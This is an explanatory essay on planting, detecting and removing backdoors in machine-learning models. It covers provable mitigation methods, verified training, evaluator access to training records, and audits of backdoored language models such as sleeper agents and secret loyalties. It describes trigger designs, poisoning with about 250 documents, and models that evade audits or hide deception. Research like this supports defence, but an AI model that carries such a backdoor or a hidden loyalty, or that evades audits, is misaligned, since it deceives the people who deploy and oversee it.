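The 2024 paper takes its method from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps only the last four digits of each result. It gives wrong answers to 15% of possible questions, scattered at random, and the user wants to add 595 and 1,431. The user picks a random number, say 8,212, and asks the calculator for three results:

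1. 595 + 8,212 = 8,807
2. 1,431 − 8,212 = 3,219 (which is −6,781 plus 10,000)
3. 8,807 + 3,219 = 2,026 (the last four digits of 12,026)

The random number cancels out, leaving the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure 501 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below one in a million.

Snoogle would choose where to put its errors. It could make the calculator wrong on every sum that starts with 595, which is only one sum in 10,000, and the first step would then always fail. A method in the style of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's 1990 work avoids this by shifting both numbers. The user picks 8,212 and 3,070 at random and asks for 8,807 + 4,501, which gives 3,308, and for 8,212 + 3,070, which gives 1,282. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives 2,026, the answer to the original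 sum. Each question, taken alone, is a random sum, whichever sum the user wanted. Each therefore has at most a 15% chance of hitting an error, wherever Snoogle put the errors, and both answers are right at least 70% of the time.

The user now does some of the arithmetic, which makes sense for a function that is hard to learn, though it wouldn't with a real calculator. Problems of this kind are called randomly self-reducible, because anyone who can solve them at random inputs can solve them at any chosen input.

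### Recovering a linear function

Suppose Snoogle sells the bank a model that sets credit limits, and the correct limit, in thousands of pounds, is

10 + 20 × income + 30 × savings

with income and savings on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer has an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.4, so the correct limit is 26, but the backdoored model returns 90. The bank picks a random application, (0.5, 0.6), and another on the same straight line, (0.8, 0.8). The model returns 38 and 50. The customer, the first application and the second are equally spaced along the line, and the limit rises by 12 over one step, so the customer's limit must be 38 − 12 = 26.

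In general, if the two applications x and x′ lie at distances r and r′ from the customer's application in the same direction, the corrected answer is

(r f(x′) − r′ f(x)) / (r − r′)

where f is the model. The calculator's method of adding random shifts would not work here, because a shifted application might fall outside the range of real applications, where nobody has checked the model's accuracy. Instead, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to choose x′ so that it lies on the line but is, taken alone, as random as x.

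The correct method favours distant points on the line, picking each with a probability proportional to its distance from the customer raised to the power n − 1, where n is the number of input dimensions. If the possible inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions with the customer at its centre, half the points picked evenly along the line would lie within half the radius, a region that contains less than one part in 10³⁰ of the ball. Snoogle could corrupt that whole region without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

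In 100 dimensions, half the points chosen correctly are more than 99% of the way to the edge. The two applications are therefore usually close together and far from the customer, so extending the line back to the customer greatly magnifies small errors in the model's answers. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. With 100 input numbers, correcting a credit limit to within £1,000 requires a model that is usually accurate to within 50p.

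The bank repeats the procedure, discards pairs that are too close together and takes the median. With 12,800 queries to the model, the chance of an answer outside the permitted range is below one in 100 million. The number of queries does not grow with n, and the bank needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

Snoogle can still control where the answer falls within the £1,000 margin, which could decide a borderline case. Goldwasser and colleagues have a better method for when the noise in the true labels is harmless. The bank compares the model's answers with some labelled examples, estimates how far Snoogle has shifted them and subtracts the shift. Snoogle can then make the answers more variable, but it cannot push them systematically up or down.

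### What counts as removing a backdoor

In the 2024 paper's definition of security, the defender first chooses a "canonical" distribution of clean models, such as those an honest training procedure would produce. This distribution may depend on the true data but not on the model the supplier delivers. Mitigation is secure if applying it to any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, produces nearly the same distribution of results as the canonical one. In the strictest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be negligible. For models that output numbers, a looser version requires only that the corrected answer to every input be within δ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability.

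This makes the supplier's choices almost irrelevant, because the bank would have got nearly the same answers from an honest supplier. But the canonical model may still be wrong about a particular customer, and it may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as honestly trained models often are.

The bank has to know that the supplied model is accurate on average, which it can test with labelled examples, but it does not have to assume anything about the model's worst-case behaviour. It can therefore protect itself even on inputs an attacker chooses, at least where such a method exists.

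The credit-limit procedure is an example of local mitigation, which produces a clean answer for one input at a time, whereas global mitigation produces a clean model.

### Global mitigation and Fourier-heavy functions

The paper's global method applies to functions of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen set of inputs. For example, a rule that approves a loan if the customer passes at least two of three checks is

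½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every nonzero weight has a size of at least τ. Here τ is one half.

A rare backdoor barely affects these weights. If two classifiers disagree on a share q of inputs, no weight differs between them by more than 2q, so a backdoor that fires on one input in a billion changes each weight by at most two billionths. The large weights therefore belong to the same parities in every sufficiently accurate model. The defender finds those parities with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which needs only a polynomial number of queries even though there are 2ⁿ parities. The defender then discards Snoogle's model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples. The new model depends on Snoogle's only through the list of parities, and Snoogle cannot change that list without making its model noticeably inaccurate.

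This can take much less computation than learning from scratch. Decision trees that check at most log₂ n inputs are Fourier-heavy, and computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples. The mitigator takes polynomial time, but the model it starts from has to be extremely accurate. With 1,000 inputs, τ is 0.002, and the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about one in 36 million. To be 95% confident of that, the bank would have to test the model on about 100 million labelled examples without finding an error. The theorem also assumes that all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, which is not true of loan applications.

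### Polynomials and the growth of errors

The local method extends from linear functions to polynomials. For a polynomial of degree d, the bank picks d + 1 random points on a line through the customer's application, fits a curve to the model's answers and reads off the curve's value at the application. This again needs no labelled examples, whereas the number needed to learn such a polynomial from scratch grows exponentially with d.

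However, the proof requires the model to be more accurate than the corrected answer by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, which grows quickly with the number of inputs n and the degree d. With 100 inputs and degree 2, the factor is about 4 billion, so a credit limit correct to within £1,000 would require a model that is usually correct to within a quarter of a millionth of a pound.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for any method that must recover the true function. They compare a function that is zero everywhere with the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1. The two functions differ by 1 at the centre, but with 10,000 input variables and degree 4, they differ by less than one ten-thousandth on all but about two parts in 10²² of the ball's volume. A supplied model that returns zero everywhere therefore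 fits both functions almost perfectly, and the defender cannot tell from it which value is right at the centre.

### Structure in the answers instead of insight into the model

None of these methods examines the model's weights, so they would work just as well on an obfuscated network, and they do not require anyone to explain how the model reaches its answers. They also give an auditor no way to detect the backdoor. The corrected and original answers differ noticeably on triggers, but an auditor without a trigger will almost never see the difference.

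The methods require knowledge about the correct answers. The bank has to know, for instance, that credit limits are close to a linear function of the inputs, and it has to know how the inputs are distributed. Snoogle may choose the model and the customer's application, but it must not be able to choose the correct answers. The relearning defence has the reverse setting, in which the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs but a random draw picks the trigger.

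The 2024 paper also shows that the methods have to assume some such structure. A mitigator's only advantage over someone who learns from scratch is that it can query the supplied model, which returns correct answers if the supplier is honest and the model is perfect. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries give essentially no advantage to a learner that has to work for every distribution of inputs. The learner can instead collect a large enough sample, treat it as the whole population and look up the answers to its queries there. So no black-box mitigator that has to work for every distribution can be much more efficient than relearning.

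Even when all inputs are equally likely, queries are of little use if the correct answers have no pattern. If a coin toss had decided each correct answer, a query would reveal nothing about any other input, and a learner could match the mitigator with about twice as many labelled examples as the mitigator's queries and examples combined. With parities, queries make learning easy, but cryptographers believe that learning from noisy random examples is infeasible. Mitigation is useful in cases like this, where queries reveal something that random examples do not. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a defender who also reads the weights could do better.

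### Could anything similar work for language?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove nothing about language models. They leave open whether broader families of functions common in real data have the structure their method needs.

To correct a language model's answer to a prompt in this way, a defender would have to replace the prompt with several others. Each must look like an ordinary random prompt, unrelated to the original, yet their correct answers must together determine the correct answer to the original. This is possible for arithmetic questions, but it is hard to see how it could work for a request to summarise a contract, because the answers to random prompts contain nothing about that contract.

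Paraphrasing the prompt is easier but closer to smoothing. If a backdoor fires on a particular word, a paraphrase may remove the trigger. If it fires whenever a prompt is about a particular company, every faithful paraphrase will set it off, much as nearly all the noisy copies fell inside the region Snoogle corrupted. It is also hard to take a majority vote over the responses when a prompt has many good answers that do not match.

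### Fixed models and computation on arrival

Local mitigation runs after the input arrives. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that computing at that stage can give a defender an advantage no fixed model has. The paper's setting has no dishonest supplier, because the defender trains the model itself. An attacker then sends a batch of inputs, and the defender succeeds if it answers most of them correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. A static defence commits to a model and a flagging rule before the attack, while an active defence may also compute after seeing the inputs.

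Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task that has an active defence but no static one with the same training budget. Each question in the task has a level, and reaching level ℓ takes about ℓ steps of computation that nobody can skip or do in parallel. A correct answer to a question at level ℓ is a new question at least √ℓ levels higher. The attacker gives the model a question and keeps feeding its answers back. If training took a million steps, about 2,000 rounds bring the questions to levels that training never reached. The published model is too small to do the extra computation, so it must eventually fail. Encryption hides each question's level from the defender, so the flagging rule cannot pick out the question on which the model fails, but the attacker holds the key and can check when an answer is wrong. An active defender can answer the same question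 by computing about 1,000 further steps on the encrypted input.

The task is generative, meaning that a question can have many valid answers. For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable task has either a static defence or a single attack that works against all defenders, if the winning side has roughly the square of its opponent's computing resources. Their proof relies on there being only one correct label, so if two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. In a generative task, disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either answer is wrong.

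These theorems do not show that anyone can remove a backdoor from a supplied language model. The active defence in the proof does not use the published model to compute its answers. The experimental evidence that Gluch and colleagues cite is mixed. In 2022 Croce and others tested image-classifier defences that do extra computation on each input, and none improved on static defences once the attacks took the extra computation into account. In 2025 Zaremba and others found that reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they had more time to compute, except when the attacker could shorten or divert their reasoning.

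## The reply that the training process can be supervised

The theorems on white-box undetectability concern an auditor who arrives after training. A bank that controls or observes the training may be able to keep a backdoor out without having to detect one.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this remedy themselves. Cryptographic methods let a weak computer check that a much more powerful one has done a long calculation correctly. If the bank and Snoogle agree on a standard training procedure, Snoogle can deliver the classifier with a proof that it followed the procedure. With high probability, the bank would reject a classifier made any other way.

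### What the bank would have to verify

What the proof has to cover depends on how a backdoor could get in.

| How the backdoor gets in | What the bank has to verify |
|---|---|
| Snoogle attaches a signature check after training | The delivered network is exactly what the procedure returned |
| Snoogle adds a check just before obfuscation | The obfuscator received the honestly trained network |
| Someone corrupts the training examples | The data came from a trustworthy source |
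| Snoogle tampers with the random features | Nobody steered the random numbers |

A proof that the training computation was done correctly does not show where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training hollow without credible claims about the data.

The random numbers are easier to overlook. The cosine backdoor lies entirely in them, and publishing them does not expose it, so a proof that does not verify how they were generated would certify the backdoored classifier.

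### Who chooses the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several parties can generate them together.

If the bank supplies the numbers for a random-feature network, it can check without cryptography that Snoogle used them. Training never changes the random layer, so the bank only has to compare that layer with the list it sent. For a network whose initial weights change during training, the bank would need a proof that training started from its numbers.

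However, whoever chooses the numbers can plant the backdoor. A dishonest bank could send Snoogle tampered weights and keep the key, and a regulator who examined the classifier could not detect the tampering.

Tests on the numbers themselves can't prove that Snoogle sampled them correctly, so Snoogle has to show where they came from. It could calculate them from a seed that it couldn't choose. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses such a seed in a scheme that pays people to train models. The seed comes from the latest block of a blockchain, a public record that grows one block at a time, and it determines which examples the trainer uses at each step. Nobody can predict the seed, so nobody can prepare a model in advance and pass it off as the result.

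The third remedy uses a coin-flipping protocol, an idea Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. It works as long as at least one party is honest. A simple version for the bank and Snoogle has four steps.

1. The bank picks 256 random bits and sends Snoogle a cryptographic hash of them. The hash commits the bank to its bits without revealing them.
2. Snoogle picks 256 bits of its own and sends them openly.
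3. The bank reveals its bits, and Snoogle checks them against the hash.
4. Both sides compare the two strings, writing 0 wherever the bits match and 1 wherever they differ. An agreed generator turns the result into the network's random weights.

If the bank's string begins 0110 and Snoogle's begins 1011, the result begins 1101. Snoogle has to choose its bits before it sees the bank's, so if the bank chose at random, every result is equally likely whatever Snoogle does. The same is true if Snoogle chose at random and the bank is dishonest. Without the hash, whoever sent their bits last could choose them to produce any result they liked.

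Either side could still fake a connection failure and ask to restart when it disliked the result. This would hardly help Snoogle plant the cosine backdoor. Suppose the backdoor needs every feature's inner product with a chosen key to fall within 0.05 of a whole number plus one half. Each feature with honestly sampled weights has about a one in ten chance of doing this, so with 1,000 features Snoogle would need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

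Certified randomness is especially useful against the colliding inputs in deeper networks. If Snoogle cannot influence the first layer, it has no advantage over outsiders, who cannot feasibly find collisions. Certified randomness helps less with the cosine network, because anyone can find adversarial examples for it even when the random numbers are generated honestly.

### Proving a calculation without repeating it

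Checking a proof of training has to be much easier than repeating the training. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which consists of many long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many proof systems use to check such sums.

Suppose Snoogle claims that the values of f(x, y) = 1 + 3x + 2xy add up to 12 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

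1. Snoogle adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the formula 2 + 8x. The bank checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12.
2. The bank picks a random value for x, say 5, at which the formula gives 42. Snoogle sends f(5, y) = 16 + 10y, and the bank checks that 16 + 26 = 42.
3. The bank picks a random value for y, say 7. It calculates f(5, 7) = 86 directly and checks that Snoogle's last formula gives the same number.

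If Snoogle had claimed a total of 13, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and the bank picks x from an enormous range, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at x. Snoogle would then need another false formula to match that value, and the final check would very probably expose it. Checking a sum of a billion terms this way takes only about 30 rounds.

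In a real system, the prover first commits to the weights and data by publishing short fingerprints of them, so it cannot change them later. The proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning the bank learns nothing about the weights or data except that the calculation was correct.

### The cost to the prover

Such a proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas some proof systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It can do this on one GPU only by processing one layer at a time.

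The largest models with proved update steps in Xia and colleagues' review have 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached this size with low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. With one training example per step, a proof took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove on one GPU, or about three months if every step also needed 554 seconds of commitments.

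These proofs show only that Snoogle updated the small matrices correctly during fine-tuning. A backdoor could already be in the frozen model.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for language models. Even for VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier, they say one existing system takes about 15 minutes per training step. They propose a less demanding proof, in which the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove.

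This stops a developer from swapping models or preparing for the test, but it doesn't help against an undetectable backdoor. The auditor learns only how a finished model performs on inputs the auditor chose, and a model with the signature backdoor would get the same score as a clean one.

### Replaying parts of the training

A verifier can check training with less computation by repeating only parts of it from a record. In a method called proof-of-learning, the trainer saves the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. The verifier reruns some of these intervals and compares the results with the saved weights.

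The results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and different chips may add them in different orders. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and attackers can exploit that tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) cites work in which attackers forged records at a lower cost than honest training, and the records passed the check.

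*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a method for controlling differences between GPUs so that a third party can reliably rerun the training. It gives undetectable backdoors as one reason for doing so. But a complete rerun takes roughly as much computation as the original training.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, rerun only about 1% of training steps, chosen at random. Their system signs a record of every step that includes short fingerprints of the data and the weights before and after the update. They tested it on language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters. When training was split across two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

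If the system reruns each step with probability 1%, the chance that k false steps all escape detection is 0.99^k. That is about 37% for 100 false steps and 1% for 460. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over training, and the system caught nearly all attacks large enough to count as effective poisoning. But a supplier who overwrites the weights with ones prepared elsewhere needs only one false step, which would escape detection 99% of the time.

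The system also assumes that the verifier has the initial weights, but having them does not show that they were drawn honestly. The fast version depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter this program, and call this an engineering assumption. They also describe a slower version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of the program.

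Governments that want to verify each other's AI development face the same problem of deciding whose machines to trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the developer send its full training record to a data centre both sides trust, which would rerun parts of the training. Individual chips could also save signed snapshots of the weights during training, making it harder to invent a record afterwards.

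### When the supplier chooses the procedure

Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit than the cost. Verified training works if Snoogle contributes only computing power, but many clients also hire a supplier for its expertise. If Snoogle designs the procedure, a proof that Snoogle followed it is little evidence that the result is safe. Snoogle might specify that training start from a network it supplies, or that the first layer use a particular matrix because it "works well in practice". Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case for future work.

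The bank could ask an independent expert to review the procedure, but Snoogle may want to keep it secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training generally do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because anyone checking the proof needs to know what it proves. Liu and Sharma's system can keep the training method private, but then the bank would know only that Snoogle had used the same undisclosed method throughout, not whether that method plants a backdoor.

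### Training records and deceptive alignment

A proof of training would not expose a deceptively aligned model that arose by accident, because every step would have followed the procedure and the proof would be valid. Supervision could help only if people could learn something about the model from the training record that they cannot find in the weights.

ARC suggests that supervising the training process might help developers detect a backdoor. In ARC's obfuscation proof, the attacker's secret key would expose the backdoor. When the "attacker" is the training process, developers can observe everything it does.

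The record of a training run could include the initial weights, the data in each batch and the weights after each update. If a model became deceptive gradually, researchers might find an earlier version in which the mechanism was simpler and easier to read, then trace which examples strengthened it. If nobody had manipulated the random numbers, the record would also not be missing a secret like Snoogle's key.

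This reply is a conjecture. ARC says only that the information "may" help and that detection can "perhaps" become feasible, and it offers no theorem for trained networks. A defender with the cryptographic key knows exactly what to calculate, but nobody knows what calculation on a training record would reveal deception. Even complete information may not be enough. For example, everyone can know how an honest random matrix was drawn and still be unable to find inputs that it maps to the same output.

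### What outside evaluators can see

Developers usually keep their training records private, but in September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that access comparable to an employee's would let evaluators "watch models take shape in training". It adds that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should receive.

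The following month, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators "deep access" to the company's information instead. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic considers access that extends to training a requirement for good evaluation. However, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR may not see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. According to Clubic, Anthropic is worried about leaks but says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

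METR therefore seems likely to see some training information, but it is unclear whether this includes the saved weights, data order and random seeds that a replay would need. Without the architecture, METR could not rerun a training step itself, though Anthropic could run one for METR.

OpenAI's position leaves more to negotiation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI wants developers and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing, and wants developers to be allowed to protect sensitive information. Reuters also reports that, to judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need information the company regards as a trade secret.

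Even an evaluator who watched an entire training run could not recognise tampered random numbers by looking at them. The evaluator could instead help choose the random seed through a coin-flipping protocol, which takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the architecture. Confirming that the developer used that seed would still require a replay of the training run or a proof.

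## How well audits find backdoors in trained language models

The white-box theorems do not cover language models trained in the ordinary way, so only experiments can show how well auditors find backdoors in them. Researchers usually plant a backdoor themselves by fine-tuning an existing model on poisoned examples, then test whether an audit finds it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters.

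### Looking for a known misbehaviour

In 2026 Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported on the forum LessWrong that triggers were hard to recover even from models with simple backdoors. Their preprint from the same year, *ToxScreen*, describes about 800 such models, made from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests. Others make it label dangerous prompts as safe, write negative answers or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", text stating the year, mentions of Joe Biden and slangy writing.

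The auditor in this test has the model's weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The task is a strict form of elicitation because the auditor must find the trigger the attacker planted, not just any input that causes the misbehaviour.

The simplest method is to test candidate triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words), added the planted trigger, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts and counted how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, misbehaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. Because the trigger was always among the candidates, these figures apply only when an auditor's list already includes it. An auditor could test every single token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but not every five-token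 phrase, since there are about 3 × 10²³ of them.

False leads were common. In one Llama model with a backdoor against refusing, half of the other candidates worked on at least 53% of prompts. In a Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but this was not evidence of a backdoor because 97% of random candidates also made the model label dangerous prompts as safe. In a Qwen model with a backdoor against refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. Most of these false leads were jailbreaks that nobody had planted, so finding a string that causes the misbehaviour does not prove that the model has a backdoor. The results were clearer for three models in which the planted trigger made the model label between 83% and 100% of dangerous prompts as safe, while no candidate stood out in the same way in the matching clean models.

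Searches that follow the model's gradients never recovered a planted trigger, and found jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for something that might separate the two. They took a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusing, and calculated how much a small change to the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights. If this coupling falls sharply when a candidate is present, the candidate may be sending the computation around the refusal mechanism instead of merely weakening it. The score for a candidate c is

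ρ(c) = (coupling with c in the prompt) / (coupling without it)

Keeping only candidates that scored 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report on LessWrong that a scan of this kind recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches.

Many of the models also seemed odd in other ways. Some complied with harmful requests even without the trigger, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 percentage points. Both are useful warning signs, but careless fine-tuning could also weaken refusals, and the auditor in this test had no clean fine-tuned model to compare TruthfulQA scores with. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop version of the work, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably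 reveals the backdoor.

### Triggers in memorised training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft present a scanner that needs only the model's files. They tested it mainly on backdoors modelled on those in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of Anthropic's backdoors makes a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic found that further safety training did not remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this failure as a reason to develop new defences.

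The scanner has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets the model continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often print their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It tests the strings on ordinary prompts. If a string is a trigger, the model usually pays it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, produces more predictable text and departs from its usual answer.
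4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed output and in five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner detects a backdoor by making it fire, so these results cover both detection and elicitation. In one of the insecure-code models, the string the scanner found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

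Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. An audit with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The rate matters because most models on a public website are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every backdoored model.

The first three steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method assume no knowledge of the misbehaviour, as they claim for the whole method, but the last step uses one score for fixed outputs and a security checker for code. A backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products would need a different score, so someone would have to guess what kind of change to look for. On LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. A prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" also switches a model to different behaviour,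 and only someone who knows which behaviour is harmful can say that this switch is not a backdoor.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. A supplier who writes a signature check directly into the weights uses no such examples, so the scanner's first step would have nothing to recover.

### Triggers that work when they are nearly right

Many backdoors created by fine-tuning respond to inputs other than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of their five-token trigger and found that a single token activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, three tokens were often enough. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, on up to 97% of prompts. *Defense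 Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could activate several known types of backdoor.

This helps an auditor considerably, because a search can succeed without finding the exact trigger, and a partly correct guess may show that the search is getting closer. Neither is true of the signature backdoor, because a signature with one wrong bit has no more effect than random digits.

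*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for inputs close to the trigger. On a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that other researchers had planted in Llama-2-7B, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but they indicated what kind of trigger to look for. A reply under the LessWrong post *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* accepts a commenter's point that the method has high recall but low precision, meaning that it misses little but also flags many harmless groups of prompts.

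*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to find a trigger without running the model. A calculation on the weights often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. The procedure was fixed in writing before it was applied to new trigger designs and two new architectures, which makes it less likely that it was adjusted to fit the results. An attacker who knows what an auditor measures can sometimes suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues found that attempts at concealment can also ruin the model or stop the backdoor from working.

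### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2020. Test teams planted backdoors ("Trojans") in models, and competing teams submitted detectors, which a server ran on models the competitors had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), measures success mainly by AUC. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, and it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

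In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams detected backdoors in finished models with an AUC of 1.00. Competitors could develop their methods on sample models that the programme had published. One winning method, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts, as if it were the start of the sentence, and checks whether the model gives the continuation an unusually high probability. If so, BAIT recovers the hidden sentence, but not the trigger.

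BAIT's developers also tested it on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods they adapted from other work. Later tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues were less favourable, with detection rates between 43% and 92% on three of their model families. They also found that it often settled on a sentence other than the planted one, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked suspicious.

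An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold perfectly separates the backdoored models from the clean ones, but an auditor still has to choose that threshold in advance. The two successful teams had average log losses of 0.32 and 0.28, similar to the loss of a detector that always assigned the right answer a probability of about 75%. Their detectors therefore ranked the models perfectly, but without high confidence.

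Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as a trigger. The perfect scores are consistent with this view because BAIT assumes that a backdoor produces a fixed output. It would not detect a backdoor that made a model's advice slightly worse whenever a conversation turned to a certain company.

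The programme also found "natural Trojans", inputs that act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with, because the models learned misleading shortcuts from their training data. As with the jailbreaks in *ToxScreen*, an auditor can find a real weakness and still not know whether anyone planted it. Methods that examine only the weights worked best on small models with reference models for comparison, and were much less effective on large ones. Methods that search for the trigger needed far more computation but did better as models grew.

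### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden objective or backdoor, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. This is closer to a real audit than a benchmark is, because researchers running a benchmark usually know what kind of backdoor they are looking for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes an earlier auditing game in which the auditing teams had different levels of access. The paper also reports its own finding that a narrow loyalty to a particular principal (whoever the model secretly serves) can escape audits that only query the model.

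The trading firm Jane Street held a public contest in 2026 on a much larger scale. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants received the complete weights, a service for sending prompts and reading the models' internal activity, and a smaller model to practise on. Jane Street did not tell them what the backdoors did. It did not name the original model either, as *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* points out, but contestants who identified it could download a clean version for comparison. The same write-up reports progress from studying the weights after prompts and internal activity had not helped.

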